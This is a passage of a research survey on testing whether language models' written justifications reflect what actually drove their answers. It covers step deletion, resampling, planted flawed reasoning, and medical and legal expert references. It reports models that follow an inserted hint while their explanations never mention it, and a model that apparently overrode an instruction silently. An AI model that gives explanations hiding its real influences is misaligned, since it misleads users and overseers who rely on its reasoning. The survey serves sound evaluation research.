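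One of their own results looks like silent rebuilding. Kimi-K2.5 scored 94 points higher on math when it wrote out steps, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only about 1 percent of the time. The reasoning as a whole was necessary, and almost no individual step was. (The gap implies an accuracy of about 2 percent without steps, which is low enough for grade-school math that part of it may be another scoring fault.)

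When the answer depends on supplied text, an auditor can block the rebuilding by deleting the step and its source together. Suppose the model answers the Hale question like this:

| S1 | Step 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Harbor Museum |
| Kept | Deleted | Harbor Museum |
| Deleted | Kept | Harbor Museum |
| Deleted | Deleted | West Museum |

Deleting only the source or only the step has no effect, so a test of either by itself would classify it as unused. The last row shows that the answer depends on knowing who wrote *Winter Letters*, and that the model can get this from either the source or the step. The method is less useful for medical questions, because a model can rebuild a step from what it learned in training, and the auditor can't delete that.

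### Letting the model write a different step

Another option is to replace the step instead of deleting it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) have the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, so only the second set is sure to include the sentence. In the first set, many of the new sentences say nearly the same thing as the original, so the researchers discard the continuations that begin with a close match. A sentence is important if the two sets lead to different final answers.

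The text given to the model never has a gap, because the model could have written all of it. If the model reconstructs the missing idea, it usually has to do so in its written steps, where the researchers can find it.

Their main example asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19. The model's expected accuracy jumps at that sentence. Cutting the reasoning off there and asking for an answer, as Lanham and colleagues did, misses the jump because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

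Across the traces, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt were more important than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. This makes the method harder to apply to citations, which are normally attached to statements of fact. Once a model has written "I need to find out which manuscript the son wrote", it will probably find S1 whatever words come next. The cited step "Liam Hale wrote *Winter Letters* (S1)" would then get a low score, even though the answer depends on it. Bogdan and colleagues concede that their analysis doesn't fully deal with steps that the model would have reached by several routes.

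Resampling measures total effects. To estimate direct effects, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. This is the masking method that came closest to AttriCoT. The two measures correlated only loosely, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is expected, since a sentence can have a large total effect and a small direct one.

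The evidence comes mainly from 20 reasoning traces by one model with 14 billion parameters, on math problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The method also takes a lot of computation. A typical trace had 144 sentences, so testing all of them would take about 14,400 continuations.

### When the answer is already settled

Some steps come too late to affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning traces after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i. The change was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

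The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Across four sets of math, logic and science problems, it came on average 13 to 23 percent of the way through Gemma 4's reasoning and 43 to 68 percent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. The models often went on to question and recheck the answer, but their forced answers stayed confident.

To see whether the later text mattered, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math problems. The model kept its answer 61 percent of the time when they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and 95 percent of the time when they altered a fifth of those after it. When they altered half the numbers, it kept its answer 27 percent of the time for changes before the boundary and 72 percent for changes after it.

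The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model saw only the damaged early part in the first condition, but an intact early part followed by a damaged ending in the second. The 72 percent also means the answer changed in 28 percent of runs, so the later text had some influence. Scalena and colleagues caution that it may have other uses, such as helping with follow-up questions.

The figures also leave out problems that the model could solve without any reasoning, where the answer may be settled from the start. However, a forced answer can put the boundary too late. In the base-16 example, sentence 13 had already made the right answer much more likely, but a forced answer would show this only after the conversion.

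The main consequence for an auditor is that the user doesn't see this part of the text. A reasoning model writes its justification after its hidden reasoning has ended, which in these experiments was well after the boundary. A model that settled on Harbor Museum early in its hidden reasoning would keep that answer no matter how the auditor edited the two closing sentences that cite S1 and S2. The hidden steps that produced the answer may still have used both sources. Deleting steps from the justification is therefore a weak test for such a model. The auditor learns more by deleting the sources and letting the model reason again from the beginning.

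### Planting a wrong line of reasoning

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, edit the hidden reasoning itself. They insert a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. For the Hale question, the insertion might be: "Evan Hale's son wrote *Cedar Pages*, so I should find where that is." The model passes if three things are true:

1. Its original reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or the text says why the conclusion changed.
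2. The same holds for its output after the insertion.
3. The insertion changes the conclusion of either its reasoning or its answer.

The second condition detects cases where a model's written reasoning supports West Museum but its answer is Harbor Museum, without explanation. Han and colleagues score only the cases where the inserted argument contradicts the model's own reasoning, because an unchanged answer would otherwise be uninformative.

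The benchmark has 7,186 questions in seven areas, including math, code, law and the review of scientific papers. Twelve open-weight models failed on 49.7 percent of them, mostly because their outputs were inconsistent. The models failed most often in math and code and less often in law and paper review. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and passing.

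The third condition seems too strict. Suppose the model reads the planted sentence, writes "S3 says that the nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, not the son", and returns to Harbor Museum. It has read its reasoning closely and corrected it in writing, yet it fails under the formula because neither conclusion changed. Some of the failures in math and code may be corrections like this, since errors there are easier to spot. Inconsistency is the more serious failure for a user, who would read an argument for one answer attached to a different answer.

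Han and colleagues also found that adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less faithful, which is close to the opposite of what Basu and Chakraborty concluded. The results differ partly because Basu and Chakraborty count any changed answer as a sign that the model used its steps, while RFEval also requires the output to make sense. RFEval's evidence is stronger because it compares versions within the same model family. Basu and Chakraborty's two main examples are o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, and the latter is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from its larger R1 but did not train with reinforcement learning.

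Outsiders can't easily run the RFEval test on closed models. Some interfaces verify that the reasoning is the model's own and reject edited versions. When Han and colleagues put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

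## Scoring justifications against physicians' reasoning

Removing sources, inserting words and editing steps can show what influenced a model's answer, but not whether a specialist would accept the argument. To judge that, an auditor needs an expert reference, a record of the evidence and steps that specialists used for a case. Much of the work on expert references is in medicine, where a diagnosis has to follow from recorded findings.

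### How an expert reference is built

For a benchmark called MedThink-Bench, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, collected 500 hard questions from ten public medical datasets. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question, and a third made the final decision when they disagreed. In one question, a man develops a fever and a cough a week after entering hospital with a stroke, and an X-ray shows a new patch of infection in his lung. The reference has three steps:

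1. His temperature and white blood cells suggest a bacterial infection.
2. New symptoms after a week in hospital suggest that he caught pneumonia there.
3. In such patients, if they are not on a ventilator, the most common cause is *Staphylococcus aureus*.

A step here is one inference toward the answer. The third step is general medical knowledge that isn't in the question, so a model can't support it by citing the case.

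In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) built a more structured reference from 511 hospital notes in 25 disease categories. Specialists first turned published guidelines into charts. The chart for heart failure runs from suspected (symptoms such as breathlessness) to strongly suspected (a blood marker above a set level) to confirmed (an abnormal heart ultrasound), and then to one of three subtypes. Nine physicians marked the text in each note that supported each stage and explained why. Each marked piece of text, called an observation, can support only one stage. Three senior specialists then checked the annotations.

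The shared charts prevent many disagreements, but they also mean the reference records the reasoning a guideline prescribes, which may differ from how the same physicians would have reasoned without one.

Other references begin with a model's draft. For *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four physicians annotate 680 exam questions with rough drafts from a small model beside them. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, drafted the annotations for the remaining 558. A physician and a medical student reviewed all of its drafts and left 57 percent unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but approving a plausible draft is a different task from writing the steps from scratch. Choi and colleagues also later scored DeepSeek-R1 alongside other models, and it came second when the task was to give diagnoses alone.

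It isn't clear who wrote the reference steps in MedCaseReasoning, a benchmark drawn from published case reports. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, describe the steps as written by clinicians, while Zhou and colleagues describe them as generated by a language model. Both could be right if a model extracted the steps from reports that clinicians had written. An auditor should find out how the steps were produced before treating a missing step as the fault of the model under test.

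### Scoring one case

Suppose a 58-year-old woman suddenly becomes breathless nine days after a knee replacement. The experts diagnose a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and record five steps:

1. Recent knee surgery raises the risk of a clot.
2. Her swollen calf suggests that a clot has formed in her leg.
3. Sudden breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen fit a clot that has reached the lungs.
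4. A clear chest X-ray makes pneumonia less likely.
5. Normal repeat tests for heart damage make a heart attack less likely.

A model writes that the patient has had surgery and has a swollen calf, so she probably has a clot in her leg, and that her breathlessness, pulse and oxygen level suggest the clot has reached her lungs. It correctly diagnoses pulmonary embolism, but its justification omits steps 4 and 5.

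Step recall = expert steps present in the justification ÷ all expert steps = 3/5 = 60 percent

Step recall doesn't penalize a model for adding irrelevant evidence. DiReCT's measure, completeness of observations, does:

Completeness = |E ∩ M| ÷ |E ∪ M|

E is the set of observations that the experts marked, and M is the set that the model cited. Suppose the experts marked one observation for each of the five steps, and the model cited the first three plus the woman's blood pressure tablets. The two sets share three observations and contain six different ones, so completeness is 3/6, or 50 percent. Recall of observations is 3/5, and precision is 3/4. The name "completeness" is slightly misleading, because a model that cited all five expert observations and five useless ones would also score 50 percent.

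Both measures give every item equal weight. In the hospital pneumonia case, Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two steps and scored 2/3. It missed the third step, which identifies the bacterium, and gave the wrong answer.

### What DiReCT calls faithfulness

Wang and colleagues scored diagnoses, observations and explanations separately. An explanation matches if the model and the physicians marked the same observation, gave a similar reason for it and tied it to the same diagnosis or stage. The stricter of their two explanation scores divides the number of matches by the number of observations that either the model or the physicians marked. If two of the three shared observations in the embolism case had matching explanations, that score would be 2/6, or 33 percent.

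In one note about a stroke caused by bleeding, GPT-4 Turbo found important observations but misjudged what they supported. It treated the collection of blood in the patient's brain as a minor clue, and it took a symptom that only raises the suspicion of a stroke as proof of a blocked vessel, which causes a different kind of stroke.

Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" for explanation scores that measure agreement with physicians. They did not test whether a cited observation influenced the diagnosis, so a post-rationalized explanation could get full marks.

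The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results, in percent, with different parts of the charts in its prompt.

| Supplied to the model | Correct diagnosis | Completeness of observations | Matching explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the final diagnoses | 63.6 | 37.8 | 7.4 |
| The stages of each chart | 61.0 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
| The stages and their criteria | 61.1 | 37.1 | 27.3 |

The first two columns barely change, while the explanation score almost quadruples. Part of the increase comes from naming, since a model that hasn't seen the stages can't know what the physicians called them. The prompts also differed in other ways. The score partly measures how well a model follows a chart, because the physicians annotated with the same charts. With the full charts, Llama 3 70B made more correct diagnoses than GPT-4 Turbo (65.2 percent) but had far fewer matching explanations (15.2 percent).

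One part of the dataset works almost like a removal test. Seventy-three notes lacked the finding that would have settled the diagnosis, and the physicians added it. A note on bacterial pneumonia, for example, had no culture result to identify the bacterium. With the stages in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo diagnosed 40 of these patients correctly from the completed notes and 24 from the originals. In some of the 24, it cited plainly inadequate evidence, such as a cough for bacterial pneumonia, but these diagnoses would still count as correct in an accuracy score.

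### Giving the grader the experts' steps

Zhou and colleagues' experts took about 62 hours on average to check justifications against a reference by hand, while a model grader took about 5 hours for the same assessment. Their main grader, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the justification and one expert step at a time, and marks whether the justification supports that step. Step recall is the share of expert steps it marks as supported.

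The grader's scores correlated well with the experts' scores, at 0.68 to 0.87 depending on which model had written the justifications. Without the expert steps, the grader had to infer what a question required, and the correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. It also scored the justifications far too high, giving all twelve models averages between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

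A grader can rank justifications well and still score them all too high. On the same justifications, the larger graders averaged 0.52 to 0.55, but three small ones, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.70 to 0.89. The correlations show that the grader can recognize an expert's step when it is worded differently, but they don't test the reference itself. The grader might also recognize such steps less well in another field, such as law.

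Step recall and accuracy ranked the models very differently. MedGemma-27B had the highest step recall, 0.77, but answered only 38 percent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 69 percent, but had lower step recall. Zhou and colleagues point out that models can give partly sound reasoning for a wrong answer or flawed reasoning for a right one. Another possible reason is that much of o3's reasoning is hidden, while step recall counts only the steps the reader can see. Longer justifications also have more room for the expected steps.

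### MedGuideX and its hand-picked cases

Shen and colleagues found a similar split between covering the reference steps and diagnosing correctly. They trained MedGuideX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter medical model, on decision rules extracted from clinical guidelines. On MedCaseReasoning, it covered 62.8 percent of the reference steps, compared with 50.8 percent for GPT-5.0, but GPT-5.0 diagnosed more cases correctly, 55.0 percent against 41.4 percent. The grader, GPT-5.4 mini, could credit steps that a justification only implied, so both coverage figures depend on how leniently it did so.

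Two physicians then compared the two models' justifications without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred MedGuideX for completeness in 36 of 40 comparisons and GPT-5.0 in 3, with one tie. For "evidence faithfulness", which here means sticking to the facts of the case, they preferred MedGuideX 17 times and GPT-5.0 3 times, with 20 ties.

The blinding was sound, but the selection of cases largely undermines the result because it made a win for MedGuideX on completeness almost guaranteed. Shen and colleagues chose 30 cases that both MedGuideX and GPT-5.0 had diagnosed correctly, deliberately favoring those where MedGuideX's reasoning looked better on the four qualities the physicians would rate. They also required MedGuideX's reasoning to be at least 500 characters long and its step recall to be at least as high as GPT-5.0's. They disclose these criteria in an appendix.

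Another experiment in the paper, more useful to an auditor, gave MedGuideX a guideline and a patient case, then changed one finding about the patient. Only half of the changes should have altered the recommended action. The model chose the right action in 68.3 percent of 300 cases, but two graders accepted its written reasoning from the facts to the action in only 58.9 and 60.1 percent. Roughly one in seven or eight of its correct recommendations therefore lacked written reasoning that a grader accepted.

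The model got both versions right in 51 of the 100 pairs where a changed finding should have altered the action. This at least tests whether a recommendation responds to the evidence, and it uses some of the answers whose written reasoning the graders scored. However, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the patient cases and the answer key, so the experiment measures agreement with its reading of the guidelines rather than with physicians.

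### Revising a diagnosis as results arrive

Physicians usually form an early impression, or suspected diagnosis, and revise it as examinations and test results come in. ASCENT splits its exam questions into 3,078 problems that follow this process. Each problem gives the model the findings so far, along with the reference's earlier impressions and the reasons for them, and asks for the next impression. The model therefore has to answer before a decisive test result arrives, and can't work backward from that result as it could if it saw the whole case at once.

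Of the models Choi and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the reference impressions best, with an F1 of 0.72, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.53. These scores don't assess the models' written reasons. One physician rated those on 20 problems, which is too few to compare models reliably.

To see whether models relied on the earlier impressions, Choi and colleagues altered the latest one in 75 cases:

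| Change to the earlier impression | F1, o3-mini | F1, Qwen2.5-32B trained on ASCENT |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Too specific | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Order of two impressions swapped | 0.68 | 0.61 |

o3-mini scored 0.67 on these cases with nothing altered, so the changes hardly affected its score. It may not have used the earlier impression, or it may have derived a new one from the findings, which were still in the prompt.

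The trained model's behavior is harder to explain. Choi and colleagues conclude that it learned to use the content of earlier impressions and discards one that clearly doesn't fit. But it could also have learned to copy from training steps that keep the previous impression when the new findings are inconclusive. Such a model might repeat a vague but plausible impression, which the grader would mark as wrong, and still reject an obviously unrelated one.

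Choi and colleagues also let the models build on their own earlier impressions instead of the reference's. o3-mini's F1 then fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and it did not recover in any of the 275 cases where it made a mistake. They attribute the drop to errors carried forward from step to step.

Carried errors can't be the whole explanation. The first scored step has no earlier impression to carry forward, yet o3-mini's F1 had already fallen from 0.66 to 0.14 there. By the benchmark's definition, the model should have received the same information in both conditions, so a difference in the prompts or the scoring is a likelier cause of that first drop. Carried errors may explain the further drops to 0.10 at step 2 and 0.03 at step 3, but F1 was already so low that the experiment can't show how large their effect is.

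The comparison is still useful to an auditor, who can score each step after correct earlier steps to see whether the model can take that step, and after the model's own earlier steps to see whether the whole argument holds up.

### Hints, removals and ratings in one study

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) used tests of influence and human ratings to study three closed models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The tests of influence used 100 medical exam questions.

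In the removal test, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the question exactly for every step. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This removes the evidence behind a step, not the written step. Only 10 to 12 percent of the removals changed the answer, depending on the model.

Some answers may have stayed the same because the question repeated the evidence that was removed. In one question about a baby, the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions hospital stays for bacterial infections.

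Afolabi and colleagues put more weight on the finding that a removal was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, which they take as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. For ChatGPT-5 the rates were 31 percent and 5 percent. But the model had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so one removal per question would correct about 2.5 answers and spoil about 4.6. Accuracy did fall slightly for all three models.

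The inference also has a more basic problem. If blanking out a quotation corrects a wrong answer, the quotation probably influenced that answer, which is evidence that the explanation was faithful, however bad the reasoning was. Some of the changes may also be random variation, which the study could not measure because it did not rerun the unaltered questions.

The hint test gave a much clearer result. The researchers added a line to the question saying that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from around 90 percent to between 13 and 26 percent. A keyword search found no mention of the hint in any explanation by ChatGPT-5 or Gemini. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of 100 explanations, but followed it about 80 percent of the time whether or not the explanation mentioned it.

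Following a hint can be reasonable, since a user who supplies an answer may know that it is correct. But the explanations are worrying, because most gave no sign that the hint had played any role.

For the position test, Afolabi and colleagues showed each model three example questions whose correct answer was always option B. When the correct answer to the next question was another option, the models wrongly chose B only 1 or 2 percent of the time. They conclude that position had minimal influence, which seems right for two of the models. But on the same 100 questions, Gemini scored 80 percent when the correct answer was B and 97 percent when it wasn't. It may have been avoiding B after three examples with that answer. None of its explanations mentioned position.

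The ratings came from different material, each model's answers to 30 posts from an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay readers rated every answer from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness (lay readers) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
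| Ease of understanding (lay readers) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw a large gap in completeness, but the lay readers trusted the three models almost equally and found the least complete answers the easiest to understand. A patient's trust is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation leaves something out.

Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians could not judge faithfulness just by reading the answers. The researchers also never applied both kinds of test to the same answer. The physicians did not rate the explanations that followed hints, and the researchers did not remove anything from the forum posts.

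### Good reasons and real reasons

A model can give all of an expert's reasons without having used any of them to reach its answer. Suppose the breathless woman's referral letter has the heading "possible pulmonary embolism". A model takes its diagnosis from the heading, then writes out all five expert steps with accurate quotations. Its step recall is 100 percent, and a physician would probably approve of every line. But the model still diagnoses an embolism when an auditor deletes all mention of the surgery, the calf and the test results, and it changes its diagnosis to pneumonia when the auditor deletes only the heading.

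The hint test probably produced some justifications like this. When the hint was correct, accuracy rose to 99 or 100 percent, and 9 to 14 of each model's 100 answers changed. The keyword search found no mention of the hint in any of the 300 explanations. Nobody compared these explanations with an expert reference, but an explanation that argues for the right diagnosis without mentioning the hint could easily score well.

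A faithful justification can also score low. Another model diagnoses an embolism only because the woman recently had surgery, and its justification gives only that reason. Deleting the surgery from the case changes the model's answer, but deleting the calf or X-ray findings doesn't. The justification accurately reports how the model reached its conclusion, yet its step recall is 20 percent because it includes only one of the physicians' five steps. Training the model to write the other four would raise its recall to 100 percent, but if the diagnosis still depended only on the surgery, the longer justification would be less faithful.

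Expert agreement is still worth measuring. A physician deciding whether to treat the woman for a clot needs to know whether the findings support the diagnosis, and a justification with the right steps makes that easier to check, however the model reached its answer. If steps 4 and 5 are missing, the physician can see that the justification doesn't address pneumonia or a heart attack. Comparing justifications with physicians' reasoning also reveals correct diagnoses with inadequate support, such as GPT-4 Turbo's diagnosis of pneumonia from a cough.

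An expert reference can also improve the removal test, because the auditor can use it to identify which findings ought to matter and delete those. A person should still read any justification with low step recall before treating it as a failure, since physicians can reach the same diagnosis by different routes and the reference may record only one.

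## Comparing cited facts with court judgments, and checking the graders

Courts publish their reasons, so an auditor of legal justifications can use a judgment as the expert reference instead of paying specialists to write one. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-5.4 in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, using judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They compared the facts the model cited with those the court cited, had law students and other models rate the steps, and checked how well the raters agreed.

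### The cases, the test and the prompts

All the cases concern Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The court works through four questions:

1. Interference: did the state restrict the applicant's freedom to express or receive information?
2. Lawfulness: did the restriction have a basis in national law?
3. Legitimate aim: did it serve one of the aims listed in Article 10, such as national security or preventing crime?
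4. Necessity: was it necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it met a pressing social need, was proportionate, and had relevant and sufficient reasons behind it?

If the answer to the first question is no, there is no violation. If it is yes, a "no" to any later question means a violation.

The researchers collected 30 judgments published since April 2025, and the students rated answers for 22 of them. For each case, GPT-5.4 received the numbered paragraphs of facts and national law, about 5,000 words on average, and a list of the precedents the court had cited. It had to predict whether the court found a violation and write an assessment that cited the paragraphs. The court's assessment, which the model did not see, was the reference.

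This task is easier than a real case because court staff have already selected and summarized the facts. Some of the judgments may also have been in the model's training data, which runs to August 2025.

Each case went to the model with three prompts. The basic prompt asked for a step-by-step assessment without naming the steps. The expert prompt set out the four questions. For the guide prompt, the model first read the court's official guide to Article 10 and wrote its own list of steps. (The August 2025 edition of the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the Convention* (2025) runs to 163 pages.)

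The expert prompt, as printed in the paper, reverses the last question by telling the model to predict a violation if the restriction was necessary. In the case described below, the model found the restriction unnecessary and predicted a violation, which is legally correct but contradicts the instruction. Either the printed version contains an error or the model overrode the instruction without mentioning it.

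### Citing too many facts

The court cited about 13 fact paragraphs per case, and the model cited about 21. The F1 between the two lists was 0.51 to 0.53, depending on the prompt. The model never cited a paragraph number that didn't exist.

The model's extra citations account for much of the low F1. F1 is twice the number of shared paragraphs divided by the total length of the two lists, so with rounded figures, an F1 of 0.53 implies about 9 shared paragraphs: 18/(21 + 13) = 0.53. Precision is then 9/21, or 43 percent, and recall is 9/13, or 69 percent. Without the 12 extra citations, precision would have been 100 percent, recall would have stayed at 69 percent, and F1 would have been 0.82.

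The model could not have found all 13 because the court also cites paragraphs from the parties' submissions, which Raina and colleagues did not give to the model. When they counted only the paragraphs in the model's input, recall was 0.81 to 0.86. That fits the rounded figures if about 2 of the 13 were not in it, since 9/11 is 82 percent.

High recall is less impressive when a model cites most of what it reads. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison refused to give an inmate 61 pages of internet printouts that his wife had posted to him. He said that they contained physiotherapy exercises and course material. The court found no violation, but the model predicted one with all three prompts. This table compares the citations in that case, using the basic prompt, with the average case:

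| | Court | Model | Shared | Precision | Recall | Recall of visible paragraphs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average case (estimated from rounded figures) | 13 | 21 | 9 | 43% | 69% | 82% | 0.53 |
| *Tergek* | 10 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 30% | 75% | 0.24 |

The model was given 22 paragraphs in *Tergek* and cited 15 of them. Only 4 of the court's 10 paragraphs were among the 22, and the model cited 3 of those 4. Picking 15 paragraphs at random would have found 2.7 of them on average, so the 75 percent recall is no evidence that the model could distinguish the facts that mattered. An auditor should report both the recall and the share of the available text that the model cited.

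The missing paragraph, paragraph 23, was also the most important. It describes an earlier ruling by Turkey's Constitutional Court that checking photocopies as thoroughly as books would overburden prisons. The European court relied heavily on that ruling. The model criticized the Constitutional Court for dismissing the inmate's complaint with a brief reference to its earlier case law, but never cited the paragraph that explains the earlier ruling.

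Some of the extra citations are harmless. For example, the court's assessment mentions the printouts from the inmate's wife without citing paragraph 10, which describes them, so the model lost precision for citing a fact that the court used. Other extra citations are distracting, such as those about an earlier letter from the inmate's sister, which the court's Article 10 assessment does not discuss.

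Another legal expert might also have chosen different facts from those the court cited. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Xu, Santosh and colleagues asked two human-rights lawyers to mark the relevant text in 40 cases from the same court. Their average agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lawyers can also rate a model's explanation highly even when it overlaps little with the text experts marked. In *PROSLEX* (2026), Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues' dataset of Indian criminal cases, DeepSeek's explanations had a word-overlap score of 0.15 with the experts' passages, but experts gave them 3.83 out of 4 for how well they supported the statute the model had named. Llama-3.1-70B had more overlap (0.21) but a lower rating (3.16). An F1 of 0.53 against one court's citations is therefore a reason to read the answers, but it doesn't show that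 half the evidence was wrong.

### Complete steps, uneven arguments

The students found 96 percent of the steps in the model's answers with the basic prompt and 99 to 100 percent with the other two prompts. The model most often skipped the lawfulness step. With the basic prompt, the students found that step in about 90 percent of answers and the model graders in 82 percent.

The students also rated, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly each step was argued compared with the court's version, and gave a missing step 0. The averages were 3.95 for the basic prompt, 4.22 for the guide prompt and 4.45 for the expert prompt. Raina and colleagues describe the reasoning as shallow, which is harsher than these ratings. They base this mainly on a close reading of individual answers.

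In *Tergek*, for example, the expert-prompt answer concluded that its analysis of lawfulness "strongly supports" a finding that the restriction was unlawful, but then continued to the next step. The court always decides whether a restriction was lawful, and the prompt told the model to stop and predict a violation if it was not. Stopping would probably have lowered the model's score, though, because the raters were checking for all four steps. The answer also included little about the practical burden on prison staff, which was central to the court's reasoning on necessity. Both answers that the researchers discuss in detail scored 2 on necessity.

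Better reasoning was not associated with better predictions. Of the 22 cases, the model got 18 right with the basic prompt and 17 with each of the other prompts. Always predicting a violation would also have got 17 right. Across the 60 rated answers, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was 0.08. Correct answers averaged 4.27 for thoroughness, and incorrect ones 4.20.

The accuracy figures are good evidence that a correct prediction is a poor guide to the reasoning, because a model could reach the same accuracy without reading the cases. The correlation is weaker evidence, because with sixty answers the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, and the ratings were too noisy to show a modest link.

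### What the hidden tokens leave unknown

Before writing its answer, GPT-5.4 generated an average of 1,709 tokens of hidden reasoning with the basic prompt, 2,016 with the expert prompt and 3,550 with the guide prompt. The delivered assessments were shorter, at 963 to 1,341 tokens. With the basic prompt, the summary that OpenAI's interface returned was empty half the time. (The guide prompt's higher count is partly due to a higher reasoning setting.)

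These counts show that the model did a lot of work before it wrote its reasons, but not what that work was. In *Tergek*, it could have reached the same justification in two ways. It may have gone through the four questions in order, or it may have predicted a violation from the start, because most such cases end in one, and used the hidden text to plan an argument.

The researchers did not remove any evidence, so their results measure the model's agreement with the court, not the evidence's influence on the model. Paragraph 8 would have been a good one to delete, because it reports a Turkish judge's ruling that withholding the sister's letter was unlawful, and the model cited that paragraph with all three prompts.

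The reverse mismatch also occurs, where text influences a prediction but a lawyer would not accept it as a reason. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, studied a small classifier that predicts violations in the same court's cases but writes no reasons. They used two methods to extract the words that influenced its predictions. The better method had a comprehensiveness score, adjusted so that different inputs are comparable, of 0.78, against 0.45 for random words. A legal expert read the text it extracted from ten cases and found that in seven of them the text neither supported a violation nor was sufficient to establish one. For the other method, the figure was nine out of ten. The expert was partly rejecting the format of the extracts, since many were fragments such as "000 . 8 . on 28".

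### Do the students agree with one another?

The three students rated the same 60 answers. They disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a step was present. Any two of them agreed 97 percent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14. Their ratings for thoroughness were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for ratings on a scale, was 0.09.

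Raina and colleagues respond that these coefficients are low because almost all the ratings are at the top of the scale. This explanation is convincing for the presence of steps. If two raters each marked a random 98 percent of steps as present, they would agree about 96 percent of the time. The students could exceed that by at most four percentage points, so a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa close to zero.

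The response explains the low alpha for thoroughness but doesn't show that the ratings are reliable. If every student chose 4 or 5 by tossing a coin, all their ratings would be within one point of each other, but alpha would be about zero. The answers may have been too similar in quality to tell apart, or the students may have missed the differences. Either way, we can learn little from the ratings about which individual answers were better. Averages over many answers are more reliable, and all three students ranked the expert prompt first, the guide prompt second and the basic prompt last.

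### Are the model graders any worse?

Three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, rated the answers by the same rules. They ranked the prompts in the same order as the students, but their thoroughness ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that model graders are consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

The restricted range weakens this conclusion too, because no grader can closely match ratings that are mostly noise. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, sets out two formulas that show how much this matters. The first, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability R of one:

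Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.09 and three students, this gives 0.27/1.18 = 0.23. The second, from *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026), gives √Rₖ as the highest correlation that a perfect grader could expect to reach with that average. Here it is √0.23, or about 0.48.

| Model grader | Correlation with the students' average | Share of the 0.48 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 | 50% |
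| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 | 33% |

The true maximum is probably somewhat higher than 0.48, because alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, while a rank correlation is unaffected by it. Alpha therefore understates how similarly the students ranked the answers. Still, 0.33 is a much better result if the maximum is near 0.5 than if it is 1.

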